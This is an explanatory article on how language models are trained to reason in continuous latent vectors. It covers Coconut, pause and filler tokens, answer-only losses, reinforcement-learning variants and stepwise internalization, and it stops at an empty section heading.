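# Training Continuous Thoughts Without Correct Answers for the Intermediate States

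## What is a continuous thought, and why is there no correct value to train it on?

A continuous thought is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a language model computes and then uses as its next input, where an ordinary model would write a word. A sequence of these vectors lets the model work on a problem without writing out the steps. Written reasoning, called a chain of thought, helps models with problems that take several steps, but it is slow because the model has to run once for every piece of text, and many of those pieces only keep the sentences grammatical. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the version of continuous thought that most later work builds on.

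The hard part is training. Written reasoning comes with examples to copy, and nobody has examples of correct continuous thoughts.

We will use one small problem as an example throughout. A farm has 16 eggs. The owner eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much money does the owner get from the sales? A solution using only equations is 16-3-4=9, 9*2=18.

### How a model learns written reasoning

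A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For each token $x$ the model stores a vector $e(x)$, the token's embedding. A stack of layers (the transformer) takes in the embeddings, and every layer computes a new vector at each position from the vectors at that position and the earlier ones. These vectors are the hidden states. They have 768 numbers each in the small GPT-2 model and 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B, the two models that appear most often in this research. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey, describe a token sequence as tracing a path through the space of hidden states, which the model then projects back onto the vocabulary. Write $h_t$ for the last layer's hidden state at position $t$. A matrix $W$ turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into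 probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. The loss at that position is $-\log p(\text{correct token})$, so the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight in the model. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many examples.

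In the egg problem, the correct token after "16-3-4=" is "9", and every other position in the written solution also has a correct token. During training, the model receives the correct preceding tokens as input, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. It makes each position a separate exercise with its own right answer, so if the model assigns a higher probability to "8" than to "9" after the equals sign, the loss rises at that position.

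### Feeding the hidden state back

In ordinary generation the model picks one token from the probabilities, looks up that token's embedding, and uses it as the next input. Coconut skips the token, and $h_t$ itself becomes the next input. Suppose the question, together with a marker that opens the latent stretch, occupies positions 1 to $n$, and let $F$ be the function that returns the last layer's hidden state at the last position. The thoughts are then

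$$z_1 = F(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n)), \qquad z_{k+1} = F(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n), z_1,\dots,z_k).$$

After $K$ latent steps, a second marker ends the latent section, and the model writes the answer in ordinary tokens. Training with $K$ thoughts takes $K+1$ passes through the model, one for each thought and one to compute the loss on the text that follows.

Hao and colleagues feed the vector back as it comes out of the model's final normalization layer, which keeps it from growing too large. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) first sends it through a small two-layer network. Both methods are deterministic, so the same question and weights always give the same thoughts. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws each thought at random from a bell curve whose center and width the model computes.

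Leaving out the token helps training because a gradient cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. Every operation in the latent recurrence is differentiable, so the loss on "18" yields a gradient for $z_1$ and every thought after it.

The gradient for $z_1$ gives the small change that would make "18" slightly more probable under the model's current weights, but it doesn't give the value that $z_1$ ought to have, as a label would. Hao and colleagues switch the loss off at the latent positions and define no next-token prediction there. One can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W z_k)$ and see which words are most probable, but the training objective doesn't require those words to make sense.

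### What should the first thought be?

If the model has two latent steps for the egg problem, one for each equation, $z_1$ could represent 9, the number of eggs left to sell, or 7, the number already used. It could also represent 9 together with the price, or equal the embedding of the token "9", or equal the hidden state the same model would have had after writing out "16-3-4=9". Any of these would work as long as the rest of the computation can get from there to 18.

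The written solution does not give a correct value for a continuous thought, because it labels words and contains no vectors. Each token has an embedding, but the first equation runs to about seven tokens and $z_1$ is a single vector, and the data do not specify how to combine the embeddings into one. The usual next-token loss also cannot simply carry over to the latent steps. As Shen and colleagues point out, training on the written tokens produces a model that writes tokens, which the method is meant to avoid.

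A problem can also have more than one correct route to its answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) includes this egg problem and decodes a trained model's latent steps into text. The first three decoded steps begin with 3+4=7, 16-7=9 and 9*2=18, respectively, while the reference solution subtracts 3 and 4 in one step. Both routes are correct and the model answers 18, but a loss that compared its first latent step with "16-3-4=9" would penalize that step.

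Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, had the same problem when they trained one model to predict another's hidden states. In their example, a girl has 30 history books and 25 literature books. A solver may write 30+25 or 25+30, and the two give different hidden states, $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$. The question doesn't determine which one the solver will write, so the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average, $(z^{(1)}+z^{(2)})/2$, which matches neither solution. Deng and colleagues then had the model predict a set of candidate vectors with a probability for each, and validation accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 11.2% to 20.2%. Some of that gain may have come from the written tokens, which the new version also used in training to match candidates to states.

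Even a model committed to one route has no unique vectors for it. Imagine a thought with only two numbers, eggs left and price, so that $z_1 = (9, 2)$, and a next layer that multiplies them. Store them as $(2, 9)$ instead, swap the next layer's weights to match, and the product is still 18. In general, suppose that the computation using a thought begins by multiplying it by a matrix $A$. Take any invertible matrix $R$, replace $z$ by $Rz$, and replace $A$ by $AR^{-1}$. Then

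$$(AR^{-1})(Rz) = Az.$$

Everything downstream gets the same numbers as before, so the answer's probability and the loss are exactly the same. The loss on the answer therefore provides no basis for choosing $z$ over $Rz$.

Real transformers allow somewhat less freedom than "any invertible matrix" because each layer normalizes its input. *QuaRot* (2024) restates a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection) can transform the vectors that pass between layers without changing the model's output, provided the weights are changed to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes an exception for LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, and an arbitrary rotation interferes with that subtraction. Reordering the entries still leaves the output unchanged, as *On a group of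 invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves for a full transformer block. The same paper finds that inside the attention mechanism, where the model mixes information from different positions, any invertible change works for one set of vectors (the "values") if the next matrix undoes it. So if a GPT-2 model solves the egg problem, shuffling its 768 coordinates in the same way throughout its embeddings and weights changes its continuous thoughts but not its answers to any question.

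Training usually begins with a pretrained model, whose embeddings already fix a coordinate system. Researchers could agree to use that system, which would rule out the shuffled copies. But it wouldn't settle the choice between 7 and 9, and it wouldn't identify a single correct vector, because even with every weight frozen, a slightly different $z_1$ would still lead to 18.

### The likelihood, and why it does not help

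Statistics has a standard treatment for quantities that the data leave out: average over all their possible values. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set the written and the latent case side by side. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a written solution $C$ with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_N$,

$$p(y, C \mid x) = p(y \mid C, x)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, x).$$

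The training data contain $C$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and those terms are the small exercises described above. With a sequence of continuous thoughts $L$ in place of $C$, the formula becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid L, x)\, p(L \mid x)\, dL.$$

The data contain $x$ and $y$ but no $L$, and the logarithm of an integral does not split into one term per step. For six thoughts of 768 numbers each, the integral runs over 4,608 dimensions. It has no closed formula for a transformer, and if we estimated it from random samples, nearly all of them would probably be sequences that don't make the right answer more likely. Zou and colleagues describe a similar integral, over thought sequences of every length, as intractable and train a sampler to avoid computing it.

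The integral is easy to compute for Coconut and CODI because each question leads to exactly one sequence of thoughts. $p(L \mid x)$ puts all its weight on that sequence, so the integral equals the probability of the answer given that sequence. But this gives the answer-only loss again, which doesn't specify what the thoughts should be. Even an exact value for the general integral wouldn't specify them, because it averages over $L$. Bayes' rule does give a distribution over thought sequences once the answer is known, but that distribution depends on the model's own weights and shifts as they change, so it can't serve as an independent standard for the thoughts.

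### The two datasets

Most of the experiments use GSM8K-Aug or ProsQA, and both have written solutions for every training problem.

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic word problems, with about 7,000 for training and 1,319 for testing. Deng and colleagues needed more training problems for their method, so they prompted GPT-4 80,000 times, each time showing it five problems and asking for more like them. They threw out malformed items and those whose steps did not lead to the stated answer. For the models that were to reason internally, they kept only the equations from each solution. The version used later has 385,620 training problems, with solutions that average about 20 tokens. In one problem, 30% of 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The solution is 600\*30/100=180, 600\*10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600-240=360, though the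 first two equations could be written in either order.

ProsQA is a synthetic logic test by Hao and colleagues, with 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems. Each problem lists statements about invented categories and asks a question with two options, such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The solution is a chain of statements: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus. The statements describe a randomly generated network, averaging 23 entities and categories and 36 links. A path leads from the name to the correct option but not to the other, and many links don't help reach the answer. Guessing gets half the answers right. The shortest correct chain has 3.8 links on average, and each network has an average of 1.6 chains of its minimum length, so many problems have another chain as short as the written solution.

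### What takes the place of the label

Even without a correct value for the thoughts, we can state what they should do. *CALR* (2026), a paper on visual latent reasoning, requires that the answer depend on the thoughts and that the thoughts carry a valid derivation. The answer-only loss ensures neither, since a model can reach a low loss without using its thoughts. Researchers have therefore tried other training signals, nearly all of which draw on the written solutions in some way.

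The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls a training signal indirect if it scores only readable output or an ordinary token's hidden state, and direct if it gives the thoughts themselves a target. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between weak and strong supervision. In every direct method, the designers chose the target or the procedure that produces it, so "direct" should not be taken to mean "correct".

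| Substitute signal | What the loss scores |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The tokens of the final answer |
| Staged replacement | The answer and whichever written steps still remain |
| Teacher at one position | The gap between student and teacher hidden states just before the answer |
| Teacher's whole trace | The gap between the latent steps' internal states and a shortened copy of the teacher's |
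| Summary of the words | The gap between a thought and, for example, the average embedding of the words it replaces |
| Learned targets | The gap between a thought and the vector an encoder makes from the written step |
| Decodability | How well a decoder recovers the written step from the thought |

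## What does a model learn to do with extra steps when only the final answer is scored?

If the answer-only loss were enough to train continuous thoughts, the other training signals, and the written solutions they draw on, would be unnecessary. The extra steps would have to be able to compute something useful, and training would have to find weights that use them. Experiments with the simplest kind of extra step, a token that carries no information, show that training can fail to find such weights even when the extra steps could be useful.

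### Pause tokens

A transformer that has read $K$ tokens computes $K$ vectors in each layer before it predicts the next token. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended $M$ copies of a new "pause" token, so that each layer computes $K+M$ vectors. They ignore the model's output until it has processed the last pause. The pause token's learned embedding is the same for every question and adds 1,024 numbers to a model with a billion weights.

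In the egg problem, one pause position could compute 3+4 and another 16-3, each by attending to different numbers in the question, and the position that writes the answer could attend to both. Unlike a continuous thought, what the model computes at a pause does not become its next input, so all the pauses can go through the model in one pass. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes this as a difference between width and depth. Pauses add input positions, which hardware can process in parallel, while methods that loop through the layers add computation that has to run in order.

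For pretraining, Goyal and colleagues inserted pauses at random places in web text, filling 10% of each 2,048-token sequence. They then used the ordinary next-token loss, but skipped every position where the next token was a pause. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its pauses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k:\ \tilde{x}_{k+1} \neq \text{pause}} \log p(\tilde{x}_{k+1} \mid \tilde{x}_{\le k}).$$

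The loss does not include the model's predictions of the pauses. It still trains the vectors at the pauses, because later words attend to those vectors and errors on those words send a gradient back through them. To fine-tune the model on a task, the same researchers appended 10 or 50 pauses to each question and scored only the target text that followed.

Goyal and colleagues' billion-parameter model beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks when it was given pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, while accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses in fine-tuning alone gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Adding them in pretraining alone gave clear gains on only two tasks, so most of the benefit of using them in both stages must come from what the model computes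 at the pauses while answering. The mixed results from fine-tuning alone are discouraging for continuous thoughts, because their training usually begins with a model that has never been trained with latent steps.

These are early results on small models. More recently, *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) reported gains in mathematics and code from fine-tuning alone, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method works only if it both places pauses at the boundaries between sentences or reasoning steps and leaves them out of the loss. However, pauses within a written solution also change how the gradient reaches the surrounding words, and the paper finds that this affects training even if there are no pauses at inference. These gains therefore don't establish that the model computes anything at the pauses.

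### Dots in place of written reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a problem for which they knew what the extra positions would have to compute. In 3SUM, the input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum:

$$x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 \pmod{10}.$$

Among the inputs 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three meet the condition because 7+2+1 and 5+2+3 both end in zero. Searching all triples directly is hard for a model with few layers, because attention relates positions two at a time. One solution is to write down the sum of every pair first (22 and 13 give 35) and then check whether any single input cancels one of those sums (75 cancels 35, because 7+3 and 5+5 both end in zero).

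A model can do the same with a row of dots between the question and the answer. Each dot works independently of the others. It attends to two inputs and computes their sum in one layer, and in the next layer it looks for a third input that cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter model from random weights on 10 million problems. Half of the training sequences contained the written pair sums, and half had dots in their place. On problems with 12 inputs, the model reached 100% accuracy using only dots. A model trained without intermediate tokens reached 66%, close to chance, although it made five times as many passes through the data. Both kinds of model could learn problems with six inputs.

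The researchers also checked that the dots held part of the computation. They froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were present. This fits the algorithm, which needs about half of the dots supplied. On easier problems that the model could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough.

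Next they took the written pair sums out of training, so that the model saw only questions, dots and answers. In three runs from different random weights, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The network had the capacity to solve this kind of problem with dots, since earlier runs had found weights that do so, but training on the answer alone did not find such weights in these runs.

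The kind of written solution used in training also mattered. In another experiment, the solutions checked the first digit of each triple and went on to the second digit only if the first summed to zero. Later steps therefore depended on the results of earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Eight of nine runs trained on these solutions gained nothing from dots. The ninth did well but hardly needed its dots, since it still scored 93% with a tenth of them.

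Adding dots does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations the model can perform, which is limited by its number of layers. Every dot enters the first layer as the same embedding, so if the model computes a result in its fourth layer at one dot, it cannot pass that result to the first layer at the next. Written tokens and continuous thoughts avoid this limit because the model's output at each step becomes its input at the next.

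A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding a polynomial number of dots does not take it outside that class. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is thought to be outside TC⁰. ProsQA is a problem of this kind, but its networks are small and the theory concerns inputs that grow without limit.

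Extra tokens do help within the class. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that pauses strictly enlarge the set of functions a model can compute when its vectors grow only logarithmically with the length of the input and it stores each number with a fixed number of bits. They also trained two-layer models on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). The models learned it with pauses but apparently could not without them.

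### Filler tokens in larger models

Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 got no benefit from dots on ordinary benchmarks, but the strongest models now do benefit from filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that counting numbers placed before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics, with no written reasoning allowed.

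Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in two open-weight models that had no training specific to filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The prompts included five worked examples that also contained filler. In another task, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers applied the model's own output matrix to the hidden states at the filler positions and could read the first number at early positions, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, they could usually still read the two numbers but not the sum.

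They also tested whether the model uses this content. They took pairs of addition problems that shared one number but required recalling different facts, and copied the stored attention vectors at the filler positions from the first problem's run into the second's. This moved the first problem's answer from about 96th place to about 11th among the second run's candidates. In 13% of cases, the second run gave the first problem's answer instead of its own.

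The results still fit the limit on serial depth. On the systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values at the filler positions appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answers immediately. The computation looked like a single pass spread over more positions. In written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

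The benefit is also unreliable. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B with four-digit multiplication. With no worked examples, the model scored zero with or without filler. With ten examples, most kinds of filler severely reduced accuracy, and a hundred repetitions of "pause" lowered it by 78.9 points.

These experiments show that large models can learn hidden computation without anyone supervising it, but they don't identify which part of training produced it. Frontier models are also trained on enormous amounts of written reasoning, so the experiments are weak evidence that an answer-only loss on a few hundred thousand problems would produce hidden computation too.

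### Continuous thoughts trained on the answer

A continuous thought feeds the output of the model's last layer back into its first, which removes the limit on depth. With six latent steps, GPT-2 can apply its 12 layers six times before it begins the answer. A model trained only on the final answer might learn to use this extra depth.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K-Aug. They began with a GPT-2 model already trained on written solutions, gave it six latent steps, and computed the loss on the answer tokens only:

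$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_i \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_6, y_{<i}).$$

A model trained to answer immediately got 18.7% of the problems right, one trained to write its reasoning got 43.1%, and one using continuous thoughts got 18.3%. A second latent version, whose name suggests an added projection layer, got 9.8%. The main results table lists the two latent scores as "9.8 / 18.3" without saying which is which, but a later table lists 18.3% for the plain version.

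Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model and on ProntoQA, a logic test that requires several steps of deduction.

| Setting | Immediate answer | Latent steps, answer-only loss | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K-Aug | 18.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K-Aug | 33.0% | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| ProntoQA | 78.6% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The 0.8-point difference for Llama is about eleven problems out of 1,319, well within sampling error. The ProntoQA result is less informative than the others, because written reasoning hardly helped there either.

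This resembles the result of training with dots but no written pair sums. In both cases the model had extra steps for computation, but when only the answer was scored, it performed like a model without them. GPT-2 had already learned to write out the solutions, but that didn't help it rediscover them in its latent steps.

Chen and colleagues also tried starting with fewer latent steps and adding more in stages, while scoring only the answer. Accuracy was 13.0% in the first stage and peaked at 18.7% in the fifth, the same as with no reasoning, so the problem was not that training began with too many steps. Staged replacement uses a similar schedule but keeps the remaining written steps in the loss. This result suggests that its benefits come from those steps and not from the gradual schedule.

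### Where the gradient goes

To explain the failure, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each thought:

$$\mathcal{G}(k) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The length of the gradient at thought $k$ was largest for the first thought and much smaller for the other five, a pattern the researchers call gradient attenuation. The loss on held-out problems fell early in training, while the first thoughts were receiving strong gradients, and later rose again. The researchers conclude that the model relies on the first thought and that the later ones remain almost untrained.

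The direction of the imbalance may seem odd. In older recurrent networks the gradient usually shrinks on its way back, so the earliest step gets the least. Here the answer can attend to every thought directly, and an early thought also influences all the later ones. Let $d_k$ be the gradient that reaches thought $k$ directly from the answer tokens, $g_k$ its total gradient, and $J_{jk}$ the matrix that says how a small change in thought $k$ directly alters a later thought $j$. The chain rule gives

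$$g_k = d_k + \sum_{j>k} J_{jk}^{\top} g_j .$$

The last thought receives only $d_6$, while the first receives $d_1$ and something from each of the five later thoughts. Some imbalance would therefore be unsurprising even if the model used all six thoughts.

We also can't tell from a small gradient whether a weak training signal led the model to ignore the later thoughts or whether the signal is weak because the model ignores them. If the answer doesn't depend on the sixth thought, changing that thought doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is close to zero by definition. Each problem probably makes the other worse, since a thought that doesn't affect the answer receives almost no training that could make it useful.

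Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that lacking their own training signal was not the later thoughts' only problem. The researchers added a decodability loss, which penalizes each thought directly if a decoder can't recover the matching written step from it. Accuracy was 18.2%, and the first thought still dominated the gradient. Requiring each thought to match the average embedding of the written step lowered accuracy to 13.1%. In both runs the thoughts had targets, but the model could still produce the answer without using the thoughts.

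The thoughts also moved away from the vectors the model uses for text. Chen and colleagues averaged the last-layer states at the latent steps after each epoch and plotted them in two dimensions alongside the embeddings of the written reasoning, and the latent states drifted into a separate region. This drift is expected because the loss is the same for a thought and a transformed copy of it, so it doesn't prove that the thoughts lost anything.

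Better evidence comes from a decoder trained afterwards to reconstruct the written steps from the frozen thoughts. It did worse on the answer-only models, with a loss of 0.546 on ProntoQA, compared with 0.434 for thoughts trained by staged replacement. This suggests that less of the written reasoning could be recovered from the answer-only thoughts. They might still have held some other useful computation, but the accuracy results show no sign of it.

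### Why a reward needs random thoughts

Reinforcement learning also judges only the final answer, but it compares several attempts at the same question. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes $G$ attempts, each attempt $j$ receives a reward $R_j$, and its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

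Suppose four attempts at the egg problem give 18, 18, 26 and 9, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both one half, so the advantages are 1, 1, -1 and -1. Training then raises the probability of each token in the first two attempts and lowers it in the others. In its simplest form, the update follows

$$\sum_j A_j \sum_t \nabla \log p(x_{j,t} \mid x_{j,<t}).$$

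Written reasoning has everything this formula requires. The model samples each token from a probability distribution, so $\log p$ is defined, and different attempts contain different reasoning to compare.

The question and the weights fully determine Coconut's first thought, $z_1$, so there is no probability distribution over possible vectors and no $\log p(z_1)$ to raise or lower. All four attempts would have the same thoughts and differ only in their answer tokens. A gradient could still flow from those tokens back into the thoughts, as it does under the answer-only loss, but comparing the attempts would not show whether a different thought would have worked better. Reinforcement learning on continuous thoughts therefore needs a source of randomness and a formula that gives each resulting vector a score to use in place of its log-probability.

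### Three ways to supply the randomness

At each latent step in *Latent-GRPO* (2026), the model computes token probabilities, keeps the top few tokens, and feeds back a weighted average of their embeddings as the thought. To make the average random, the method adds Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability before computing the weights. Adding this noise and picking the token with the largest result is equivalent to sampling a token in the ordinary way.

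An earlier method, SofT-GRPO, scores such a thought by the density of the noise. If $\Delta_i$ is the noise added to token $i$, the score is

$$\sum_i \left(-\Delta_i - e^{-\Delta_i}\right).$$

For a fixed noisy value, the rate at which this score changes with the token's log-probability is $1 - e^{-\Delta_i}$. With $\Delta_i = 1$ the rate is 0.63, so a correct attempt makes the token more probable. With $\Delta_i = -0.5$ the rate is -0.65, so a correct attempt makes the token less probable, even though the token was part of a thought that led to the right answer. *Latent-GRPO* shifts the noise so that it is always positive. Adding the same constant for every token leaves the weighted average unchanged, but a correct attempt now raises the probability of every token in the mixture and an incorrect one lowers it. The result is no longer a true probability density, and the paper calls it a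 surrogate.

The method also excludes attempts that never stop from the comparison. When several attempts are correct, it updates the first thought using only the one with the highest average score. Otherwise, training could pull that thought toward the average of several good ones, which may not lead to a correct answer, much as the average of the hidden states for 30+25 and 25+30 matched neither solution.

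On GSM8K-Aug, this training raised a Llama 3.2 1B model from 47.55% to 66.29%, while SofT-GRPO raised it only to 48.34%. Ordinary GRPO raised a comparable model with written reasoning from 49.51% to 62.26%. That model used about 111 reasoning tokens per problem, while the latent model used about 24 steps. The latent model gained an average of 7.86 points over four arithmetic tests, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 14.77 points on harder mathematics and science. Training collapsed without the one-sided noise, and also when the researchers applied standard GRPO directly to the latent model.

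You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, wanted a method for thoughts that are plain hidden states, as in Coconut. Their randomness comes from dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the values inside the network. Running the same step several times under dropout gives a small cloud of vectors with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Their method, SLPO, scores the thought $h$ that the model actually used as if it came from a bell curve around that mean:

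$$\log \tilde{p}(h) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. After a correct attempt, training moves the mean toward $h$, and after a wrong one it moves the mean away. The method also trains a small added component that decides when to stop thinking, with a maximum of 12 steps.

The gains in accuracy were small. On GSM8K, Coconut on GPT-2 rose from 34.12% to 35.63%, and CODI on Llama 3.2 1B from 55.22% to 55.27%. SLPO helped more when the model had eight attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose in all 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 12.07 points. Some of this improvement may come from longer thinking, because the original models always took six steps and CODI on GPT-2 took almost 12 after training. You et al. also found that successive thoughts became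 less alike, although together they covered fewer independent directions.

The reward is also a noisy measure of a thought's quality, because the model samples the answer tokens and can produce a wrong answer after a good thought. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds each thought fixed, samples several answers from it, and averages their rewards. If a thought leads to the right answer 60% of the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.49 with one answer and 0.24 with four. The method compares thoughts by these averages and adds a loss that pulls the model's predictions toward the thoughts that scored well.

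With two thoughts and four answers for each, the method averaged 70.16% on five tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 69.28% for HRPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that also uses latent reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 75.31% and 74.08%. Four thoughts with two answers each used the same number of samples but scored lower on GSM8K, at 82.49% compared with 84.46%. In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the latent thoughts with ordinary tokens, which lowered accuracy by only 1.22 points on GSM8K but by 3.80 points on a harder mathematics test.

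None of the three methods starts from a model that has learned only from answers. SLPO improves released versions of Coconut and CODI, which were both trained on written solutions. *Latent Thought Credit* starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which can already write out its reasoning. *Latent-GRPO* starts from a model trained to compress written reasoning, and the paper states that reinforcement learning alone cannot reliably create latent reasoning in a model that has only learned to write. These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding, because the rewards improved abilities the models already had, in one case by a great deal.

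### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

A gain from reinforcement learning also doesn't show whether the thoughts got better. Kshirsagar (2026) examined this in *The Weight of Silence* by replacing a chess model's thoughts before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar first fine-tuned the model, Qwen3-14B, on 12,002 positions with written explanations, then substituted four continuous thoughts, in stages, for two sections of each explanation. The last phase used GRPO, with the lowest reward for illegal moves and higher rewards for legal moves closer to a chess engine's best choice. The thoughts were deterministic, and Kshirsagar reports that the gradient reached only the words after them.

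Over 150 training steps, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. The model did not play better chess, since it chose the engine's top-ranked move about 10% of the time before training and 9% after.

Kshirsagar then replaced the contents of the four thought positions and measured the share of legal moves again.

| Contents of the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
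|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, the average of many thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same magnitude | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The 58% in the first row comes from a second evaluation of the model that had scored 61%. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or random noise worked as well as keeping them, both before and after the reward training. Replacing them with zeros ruined the model's play, probably because it had never received such an input. The thoughts barely varied with the position on the board. Their average cosine similarity across boards, which would be 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.992 before and after the reward training. So the model got better at making legal moves through changes in its weights, and the thoughts contributed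 almost nothing specific to the position.

The experiment has only one training run, and with 100 positions each percentage has a standard error of about five points. When the final model was evaluated again on 1,000 positions, 56.7% of its moves were legal. Removing the thoughts now reduced performance by a small but statistically significant amount, while replacing them with a fixed vector or noise still did not. Tests on other models have found thoughts whose content matters more.

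Kshirsagar also used the reward to train the thoughts, by sampling a token at each thought position with Gumbel noise and feeding back its embedding. The share of legal moves then rose from 44% to 50% in the same number of training steps, a smaller gain than with the fixed thoughts. Better thoughts may not help much in this task, but the weaker result could equally come from the way the thoughts were trained. The model had been trained with hidden states in those positions and now received token embeddings, and the method's gradient is only an approximation.

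## How does replacing written steps a few at a time guide the latent steps?

Staged replacement first trains the model to predict the whole written solution, then removes steps from the front a few at a time. At each stage, the model must predict the rest of the solution without having written the removed steps.

### Deleting written steps

The method began without continuous thoughts. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, deleted written tokens and put nothing in their place, which they call stepwise internalization. If a solution has tokens $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and training has removed the first $s$ of them, the loss is

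$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log p(c_{s+1},\dots,c_N,\, y \mid x).$$

For example, 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers write every number backwards because this makes the digits easier to predict, so the written steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". After training removes the first symbol, the model must go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". After training removes all six symbols, the model must give the answer immediately, and any intermediate result it needs has to come from the hidden states.

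With this method, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, although the written solutions run to 246 tokens and the same model got 0% when trained on answers alone. *Learning through Internalization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats learning the steps in writing and then absorbing them as a way to learn tasks that seem out of reach of direct training. On GSM8K, the gains were smaller and varied more between models. GPT-2 Small got 30%, compared with 13% for immediate answers and 41% for written reasoning. Mistral 7B rose from 38% with immediate answers to 51%, but Phi-3 3.8B rose only from 28% to 31%, far below the 74% it got with written reasoning.

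The order and pace of removal both mattered. On seven-digit multiplication, removing 8 tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data) worked, but removing 16 did not. Removing tokens from the end of the solution did much worse than removing them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so the model has only a few positions in which to compute them, whereas it can spread the first steps over the whole question. They also removed one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, to give the model some practice at the next stage before it began. Without this, accuracy fell to zero partway through training and did not recover.

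### Putting continuous thoughts in the gap

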